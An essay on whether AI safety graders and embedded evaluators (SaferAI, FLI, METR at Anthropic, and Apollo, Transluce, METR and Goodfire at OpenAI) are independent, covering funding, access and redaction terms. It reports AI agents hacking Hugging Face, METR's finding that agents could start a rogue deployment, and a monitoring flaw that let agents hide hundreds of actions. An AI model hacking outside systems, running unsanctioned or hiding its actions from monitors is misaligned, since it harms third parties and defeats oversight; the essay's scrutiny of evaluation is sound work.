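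It is hard to find graders with other funders to compare with SaferAI. FLI, which also ranks Anthropic first, has Tallinn on its board. Tallinn also funds AI Lab Watch, the scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, though Anthropic does not lead in every category there. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% and Anthropic 14% for planning ahead for dangerous capabilities, and put Anthropic narrowly ahead of OpenAI for sharing information about risks.

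The graders disagree more about Meta. SaferAI scores it one point higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes more explicit threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's uses more hedged language, and that the other graders also consider research and conduct. A company's standing can therefore differ widely between graders that measure different things, even if those graders are funded the same way.

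The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI agree about Anthropic, but FLI's assessment relies partly on SaferAI's work. FLI took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although FLI's own panel assigned the grades. If SaferAI overlooked a weakness in Anthropic's framework, the panel may well have missed it too.

The graders also worry about the same catastrophes as Anthropic and write in similar terms. SaferAI based its criteria partly on practices that AI companies had already adopted, which may favor the company that adopted them first. The Midas Project somewhat offsets this concern because it is one of Anthropic's harsher critics. Gallagher still calls the old Responsible Scaling Policy the strongest safety commitment that any leading AI company had made. She does not state in her essay who funds the Midas Project.

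Tallinn's money is therefore not needed to explain the ranking, but the margin is only one point, so nobody can rule out its influence. Researchers with no connection to him could rescore Anthropic and OpenAI on the 65 criteria, using the quotations SaferAI has published. This would show whether a funding tie had changed how SaferAI reads a text, but it would not test SaferAI's choice of criteria. It also would not show whether either company does what its framework promises, because the new graders would read the same documents.

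FLI could allow a similar check by publishing each expert's grades. Two of the seven experts lead organisations that Tallinn funds. If all seven had graded every area, those two would each have had to favour Anthropic over OpenAI by 1.33 points, more than a full letter grade, to create the whole 0.38-point gap. That seems unlikely. But not every expert graded every area, so one expert may have had more influence than this calculation assumes, and only FLI knows how the grades were distributed.

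### The price of staying outside

Graders who take no company money and sign no contract lack inside information as a result. The Future of Life Institute cannot assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. It also has to assume that official statements are true. Stelling and colleagues may underrate a company that manages risk well but writes little about it, and overrate one that has a detailed framework but follows it poorly.

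Disclosure can raise a company's grade, and answering FLI's survey is itself one of FLI's indicators. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Not answering probably explains only part of the fall, since the experts also cited xAI's weak testing and reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors.

Companies that disclose more are also easier to criticize. The Midas Project could fault xAI over its coding model only because xAI had published a numerical limit and a score above it. A company that had promised only to "consider honesty as appropriate" would not have appeared in the project's log for the same score, so the number of entries is a poor measure of which companies behave worst. SaferAI's ratings partly correct for this by marking down vague promises. To get a good rating, a company has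 to make specific commitments, which the Midas Project can then hold it to.

Companies can still comply with the law while keeping their detailed promises in a separate, voluntary policy. Shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this document is much thinner and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels, while the detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. The 34% they gave it is therefore a grade for promises that Anthropic was free to withdraw, and some months later Anthropic withdrew the most important one.

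A strict promise can also put pressure on the people who judge whether it has been triggered. Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, has written that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed a threshold, it might have had to stop while its competitors carried on. He does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Graders who see only the framework would reward the strict promise. They could not check his belief without the internal evidence behind those decisions, which METR has since begun to examine at Anthropic.

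## METR at Anthropic: from reviewing reports to working inside the company

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, led by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. The centre hired Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, to run the team, which became a separate organisation in 2023, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). In October 2025 METR published its first review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. A year later Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, computers and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. The six can look for evidence that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute cannot get, but only as long as Anthropic lets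 them.

### METR's money and its ties to AI companies

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for assessing risks and no donations from AI companies. It does accept free use of their models, which companies normally charge for. METR calls this free access "significant" but doesn't give its dollar value. METR uses it for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew it could disrupt all of that work. Barnes has given the free access as an example of why METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR could replace a fee with money from any donor, but only Anthropic can provide its unreleased models.

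METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. That October, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects. In August 2026, METR reported receiving commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Donors may pay a commitment over several years, so this figure is not comparable with one year's contributions, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* goes too far in doubling it to $142 million a year. Still, METR can probably now afford to lose a donor who dislikes a finding.

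METR used to accept donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation that AI company employees make or direct. Its stated rule does not mention shareholders. METR lists donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Jaan Tallinn, the Anthropic investor who also funds SaferAI, makes grants through that fund.

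In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a newsletter author, made the larger allegation that the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Coefficient Giving distributes, help to fund METR. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. Forbes had earlier reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved their stake into a non-profit vehicle, and put the stake at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that could be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the foundation holds all the shares and that he gains nothing personally.

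His reply addresses private profit, but the foundation still has a financial interest in Anthropic's value. It is less clear that any of this money reaches METR. METR's list of donors names neither Moskovitz nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which can hide the original donor. METR could largely resolve this question by publishing how much each large donor gives and any stake that donor holds in an AI company.

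Personal ties are better documented. METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

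Many of the few people who understand these systems well enough to evaluate them have worked at the companies, so a complete ban on past ties would leave few evaluators. METR could still keep people off its Anthropic team if they had recently worked at Anthropic or had a close friend there. METR's ties to its donors may push it towards harsher findings, because many of them support it out of fear of advanced AI and may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one.

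### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The first report METR reviewed was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. Holden Karnofsky, the Coefficient Giving co-founder who had moved to Anthropic, co-wrote the report with three others. For its review, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It also used its own tests of how long a task Claude models can complete, so it did not have to rely entirely on what Anthropic told it.

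In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared an unredacted version dated 11 February, then a revised version on 3 March. METR published its reviews of both, with an appendix explaining the differences between them.

METR's sharpest disagreement with Anthropic came in May. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) replied that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people are poor at judging such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI might speed up AI research substantially well before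 it could do all of it.

A small survey can miss a minority view. For example, if 20 employees answer a question and all say no, up to 14% of the whole staff could still think yes, at 95% confidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. One answer barely changes the calculation, but the person who left the question blank might have been the only one to say yes.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but was persuaded by its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Some of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Anthropic thus seems to have reached the right conclusion about the danger without giving enough evidence for it, which is a weak basis for deciding whether to release a more capable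 model.

Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. METR recommended that readers use its first review, which assessed the report as originally received. Without a review of the original version, a company allowed to correct its text during the review could end up with a corrected report and a review that finds little wrong with it.

In these reviews, METR examined only the argument on sabotage or on automated research. It did not check whether Anthropic kept every promise in its safety framework. The February report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

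One METR researcher had already worked more closely with Anthropic, spending three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems it uses to monitor AI agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) inside the company. METR reported in March 2026 that the researcher had found several new weaknesses. A reviewer who read only Anthropic's description of its monitoring might well have missed them.

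### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined AI agents that the companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they themselves used those models.

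METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running on their own without people knowing. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. The finding is uncomfortable for the four companies, which supply METR with models, and is some evidence against the suspicion that METR gives favorable reviews in return for free access.

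The companies had to approve any non-public details that METR wanted to publish. METR included a statement that the companies had not removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Readers cannot check this statement, but it is still useful because if METR felt unable to repeat it in a later report, readers would know that something important was missing.

Assessing four companies together also makes it harder for one of them to look for a lenient evaluator when its rivals have all accepted the same one, and a company that refuses to take part stands out. However, the report covered a single month, and companies train and deploy new models continuously.

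### The agreement of October 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like" access. He wanted them to verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Until then METR had mostly judged Anthropic's written arguments, so checking whether the company did what it promised would be a much broader task.

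METR and Anthropic had to negotiate over who would control publication. Days before their agreement became public, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic then became more open in the talks. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that companies allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

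Anthropic announced the arrangement the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six METR employees use company computers and office space, and have internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The METR employees do not have access to customers' data, legally privileged material, or the architecture of the models, meaning how the company has designed them.

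The French technology site Clubic explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when the risk assessment requires them. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. METR believed that the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive.

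But the architecture can affect safety. For example, Anthropic's staff can monitor a model more easily if it writes out its reasoning in words than if it reasons mostly internally. If a new design changed how much a model reasons in words, the evaluators would need to know, and under the agreement Anthropic decides whether to tell them.

METR may publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions only of information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). For example, if Anthropic removed the number of times an agent escaped its controls, METR could not publish the number but could say that the published text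 makes the problem look smaller than it was.

This right discourages misleading redactions, but it cannot settle disputes over them. Anthropic could answer that METR had misjudged the commercial danger of disclosure, and outsiders couldn't tell who was correct. A third party, such as a judge or a panel that both sides accept, could decide if it had access to the redacted and unredacted versions.

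By 23 November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The first review, dated 20 October, covers models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. The second, dated 5 November, covers automated research. Both continue a series METR began before the agreement. METR's list of publications did not yet include a separate report by the embedded team on incidents or on whether Anthropic keeps its commitments.

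### Three tiers of evaluators

Other evaluators work for Anthropic on less generous terms. The company has defined three tiers of access.

| Tier | What evaluators see | Whether they need permission to publish | Who was in it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Yes | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No, but Anthropic can require redactions | No evaluator named |
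| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | No, but Anthropic can require redactions | METR |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. It starts newer partners on a lower tier while it checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. These conditions are sensible, especially for biological weapons, but Anthropic judges whether an evaluator has met them, so an evaluator that wants to move up a tier has a reason to make its first review agreeable.

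The third partner is Accenture, a commercial consultancy. Its AI subsidiary, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to look for weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Clubic reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase, and that the two companies each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic said in its announcement that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, but the Accenture partners responsible for the work may still want to keep a valuable client. Anthropic has said that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations.

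### Conditions set by the evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, has tried to define what an independent evaluation requires. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations of AI. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information. By SecureBio's account, the standard prohibits payments that depend on the findings and prohibits companies from redacting results to hide poor performance.

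SecureBio's position at Anthropic shows the limits of such a rule. SecureBio decides what its reports say, but an evaluator in the first tier needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If Anthropic could keep a whole review private by withholding approval, it would not need to redact an unfavourable finding. SecureBio could say publicly that Anthropic had refused permission, if its contract allows that.

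On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and one employee each from METR and SecureBio. The letter lists five conditions that any AI company should meet when it brings evaluators inside. The table compares these conditions with METR's terms, as Anthropic and news outlets have described them.

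| What the signatories want | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | No payment and no veto, but Anthropic chose METR and can require redactions |
| Several organisations with different expertise and views | Only METR has the highest level of access |
| Openness about terms and findings, direct contact with the board, and a time limit on the redaction process | Main terms are public and METR can publish, but no known promise on the board or on a time limit |
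| Protection against retaliation, including secure funding | METR has other funders, but no known protection against losing access |
| The access of highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other outsiders' data | Similar access, but without model architecture or legally privileged material |

METR's arrangement comes closest to meeting the signatories' conditions on publication and access. The signatories accept redactions that protect intellectual property, security or privacy, so a redaction right does not by itself break their conditions. It is less clear whether Anthropic can withhold the architecture. The signatories' exception for outsiders' data does not cover it, because the architecture belongs to Anthropic, but they also define adequate access as the access that a company's own senior risk assessors have. Accenture probably fails the first condition, because the signatories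 do not want evaluators to have other significant business with the company.

Direct contact with the board would matter most if managers were the problem. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors. According to Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust can request an outside review but had not done so for the August report. If the trust chose the evaluator, the managers whose decisions METR examines would no longer choose who evaluates them.

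The people who drew up these conditions would benefit from them, because the letter calls for the access, secure funding and protection from lawsuits that evaluators want. That does not make the conditions wrong, but evaluators have less reason to set strict rules about their own conflicts of interest. Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research, has criticised them for this.

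*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's members share funders and staff. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board and previously advised Transluce, another evaluator whose chief executive signed the letter. Appointing several evaluators gives fewer independent opinions if they depend on the same donors and hire from the same circle.

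Bak-Coleman's second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), lists gaps in AEF-1. He writes that its check on employment misses people who recently left the company or have a job offer from it, and that the standard is too lenient about friends and relatives. He also objects that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps are relevant to METR because of its staff and funders. The forum could close them by requiring disclosure and a waiting period between jobs.

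He also objects that an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. This objection is harder to meet, because disclosure forms don't remove that incentive. A long contract that the company cannot end early would help, but the evaluator would still think about renewal as the contract neared its end.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei defended his plan by comparing it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangers before they affect the public. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, according to Clubic.

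The comparison with bank examiners explains why evaluators need to work inside the company, but METR lacks the examiners' authority. Bank examiners in the United States work for public agencies. They can legally demand a bank's records, the bank cannot ask them to leave, and their agency can order it to stop a dangerous practice. METR can only publish what it finds. SE Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

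Anthropic would hesitate to revoke METR's access over one critical report, because Amodei made his commitment in public, the company pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and METR could tell everyone that it had been expelled. Anthropic could more easily answer questions slowly, define "architecture" broadly or decline to renew the agreement, all of which would attract less attention.

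METR's researchers may word a minor criticism gently so that they are still inside Anthropic when something serious happens. An examiner who cannot be expelled doesn't face this trade-off. Each such choice could be right, but a year of them would still give readers too favourable a picture.

### Six people inside a large company

The size of the team also weakens the comparison with banking. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners whose staff rotate. He would rather have the arrangement than not, but he expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the reports, test results and training records that employee-level access brings. But John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, in the same article, called the arrangement exactly the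 kind of oversight people had been asking for.

A team of six people can discover that a company routinely ignores its safety framework, but it cannot rule out a single disastrous exception. Suppose Anthropic makes 1,000 safety decisions in a year and the team examines 50 of them, chosen at random. The team would almost certainly find at least one wrong decision if there were 100, but if there were only one, it would miss it 95% of the time.

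The team can improve these odds by concentrating on the most important decisions, such as whether to release a new model. METR's earlier test of the monitoring systems is encouraging because one person found several weaknesses in only three weeks. But the evaluators have to choose where to look, and if they rely on Anthropic's employees to point them to the important documents, they may have the same problem as the academics in Meta's election studies, who could not ask for data they did not know existed.

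Evaluators who spend months in a company's office may also adopt its view of what is normal. They hear the company's reasons every day, see how hard the staff work, and may come to regard a missed test as an understandable delay. Gujarat limited this risk by barring auditors from working on the same plant for more than three years in a row. Anthropic and METR have announced no such limit, and METR's staff were already close to the company before they started working there. They also share its concern with catastrophic risks, so both might overlook a harm that neither considers important.

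METR's confidentiality rules make this kind of drift harder to notice. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's material. METR (2026) describes similar restrictions in its other work, where only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Restricting access protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the colleagues best able to challenge the team's judgement from examining its evidence. A second organisation with the same access and different funders could examine that evidence, but in October Anthropic was still in early talks with several candidates.

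## OpenAI's four outside assessors and the terms they accepted

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, while Anthropic was still looking for a second embedded evaluator. The terms they published in mid-November 2026 give them less access than METR has at Anthropic, and give OpenAI more influence over what the public will read. OpenAI had already let outsiders examine its systems twice that summer. In the autumn it dismissed three employees, two of whom said they were dismissed because of their contacts with outside evaluators.

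### Six days on site

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its internal records of the incident. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, so its two researchers depended on OpenAI mainly for access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers started with two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

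The three researchers had far too much material to read in that time. In their report, they wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which are less reliable than human researchers and have much worse judgement. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that researchers lack good methods for working out what AI agents are doing when many act together, as they had in this incident.

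These limits cast less doubt on what the investigators found than on any impression that there was nothing else to find. If an AI agent flags a suspicious message in the records, a researcher can open it and check, but if the agent reports that a million other messages contain nothing important, the researcher can check only a sample.

The investigation was still worth having. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that it revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, neither of which made OpenAI look good. The researchers called the investigation "brief", and many people in AI safety took it as an argument for giving evaluators more access. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the researchers back, but when an investigation needs a new invitation every few days, the company can end it by not sending the next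 one, without having to refuse a request.

METR and Redwood had also each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the system it uses to monitor its agents. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI's own devices, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

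OpenAI received a 61-page report on this test. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose on their own that it had, so readers could not know whether anything was missing. A week earlier, Anthropic had agreed that METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

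### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

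KJZZ reports that each of them gave a different account on X of why they were dismissed. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. Wang wrote that she was dismissed over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

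OpenAI says all three researchers repeatedly broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that this went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that the three had left out of their public letter, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the newsletter author Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the three what this further breach was. He adds that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

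Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between these accounts. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it could have good reasons for not describing the leak. But it could also use a vague accusation to get rid of critics. The two sides seem to agree that contact with an outside evaluator was part of the case. They disagree about whether anyone shared something forbidden, and whether that was the real reason for the firing.

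The episode can harm evaluators even if OpenAI was right. An employee who helps an investigation has to decide what to hand over, often quickly and without a lawyer. Since October, employees have known that two colleagues who did this work lost their jobs, but not what they did wrong, so the safest response is to say less. OpenAI promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes by staff, which helps only if employees trust the company to judge good faith fairly. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, and a promise not to punish anyone who follows them, would give employees more to rely on.

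METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It may have had good reasons, but an evaluator that hopes to work with a company again is in a poor position to defend the employees who helped it there. Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI did not, and the following month it named METR as one of its four assessors.

### The four assignments

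On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", matching Anthropic's pledge of the same day. Ten days later OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wanted assessors to work to, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That can be sensible, since publishing an unfixed weakness may help attackers, but it also gives the company time to prepare its response.

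OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend:

- Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether models attempt this in tests or in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports.
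- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December. It will review the tests with which OpenAI looks for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and judge how well they work.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It has also agreed provisionally to assess OpenAI's monitoring again.
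- Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it computes. Its researchers will help OpenAI to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour.

Goodfire's assignment is the least like an independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but if Goodfire helps correct a model's training, someone else should judge the result.

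The assignments are much larger than the summer's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI, while the three researchers on that investigation had at most 18 working days between them.

They are still temporary, however. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. It lists three areas that assessors should cover first: how a company monitors the agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions apply to those agents, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's four assessors cover alignment thoroughly and monitoring in part, but none focuses mainly on security controls and permissions. OpenAI also did not ask any of them to check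 whether it keeps the promises in its Preparedness Framework.

### OpenAI's terms beside Anthropic's

Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in the most detail. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic on the five kinds of independence.

| Kind of independence | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and office space | OpenAI supplies tools and computing |
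| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends | OpenAI chose Apollo |
| Who holds the data | METR sees roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, except model architecture, customers' data and legally privileged material | A handful of models, selected tests and many records; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Material on agreed questions, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI authorises |
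| Who controls publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can request redactions, including of evidence |
| What personal ties exist | Some METR staff used to work at Anthropic or have friends there | OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest | Apollo and OpenAI have done research together |

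The assessors' terms differ least on payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff accept money from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI does provide free computing, which is hard to avoid because nobody else can run its internal models. Transluce can therefore run only as many experiments on those models as OpenAI will pay for.

OpenAI can review Transluce's people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to know who enters its offices, and checking for conflicts could even make the team more independent. But OpenAI could also use the review to keep out a known critic and give confidentiality as the reason.

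The terms on redaction differ more. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, but OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor sees that an ordinary researcher does not. Apollo's terms are stricter in one respect, since OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence for a conclusion and leave only the conclusion, which readers would then be unable to check.

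Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it also agreed to publish results only about models that OpenAI has released, a restriction METR did not accept at Anthropic. Outsiders know least about internal models, and the Hugging Face incident showed that an agent can do damage outside the company even when it is not on sale. The restriction is not technically necessary, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already included findings, published with OpenAI's approval, about agents that OpenAI was using internally.

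The OpenAI agreements handle disputes better than Anthropic's. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it starts with its contact person and can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. If that is not enough, Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. Anthropic has announced no comparable promise to METR. So if a serious problem appears in an internal OpenAI model, people with authority over OpenAI's managers should learn of it, though the public may not learn of it from Transluce.

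Using several organisations is another advantage, though OpenAI chose all of them and has worked with Apollo before. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint studies of how to train models not to scheme against their developers. This experience should help Apollo know where to look for problems, but it may also make Apollo slower to doubt methods it helped develop or test.

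OpenAI's protocols also cover the disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a company and its assessor. Whether a cooling-off period protects independence depends on its length and on which moves it covers. A rule that stops assessors from taking jobs at OpenAI right after an assessment removes one temptation to be lenient, but it doesn't stop someone who has just left OpenAI from assessing former colleagues.

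### What an employee can tell an assessor

Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has authorised and can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if any other employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. METR's team at Anthropic faces no such rule.

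The rule makes it hard for a worried employee to approach Apollo in confidence. OpenAI might never stop such a conversation, but the employee would know that the company would hear about it. After the October dismissals, some people will keep quiet. Even if the authorised employees are honest, OpenAI influences which problems come up by choosing who can speak to Apollo.

Apollo also cannot publish a claim merely because someone told it so. If an engineer says her team skipped a safety check because it was short of time, Apollo must, before publishing this, either confirm it another way, perhaps from the records of the checks, or obtain an attestation, a formal statement in which OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

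This rule has advantages. The engineer might be mistaken or know only some of the facts. A formal statement by the company is also better evidence than a remark by an unnamed employee, and OpenAI would find it hard to deny later.

But to ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. If only a few authorised people knew about the skipped check, OpenAI can probably guess who mentioned it. Some facts, such as a manager's spoken instruction, leave no record, so an attestation may be the only way to publish them. OpenAI might also hesitate for legal reasons to confirm an embarrassing fact in writing, even if it had no wish to mislead Apollo. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the week of the announcement over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of lost control.

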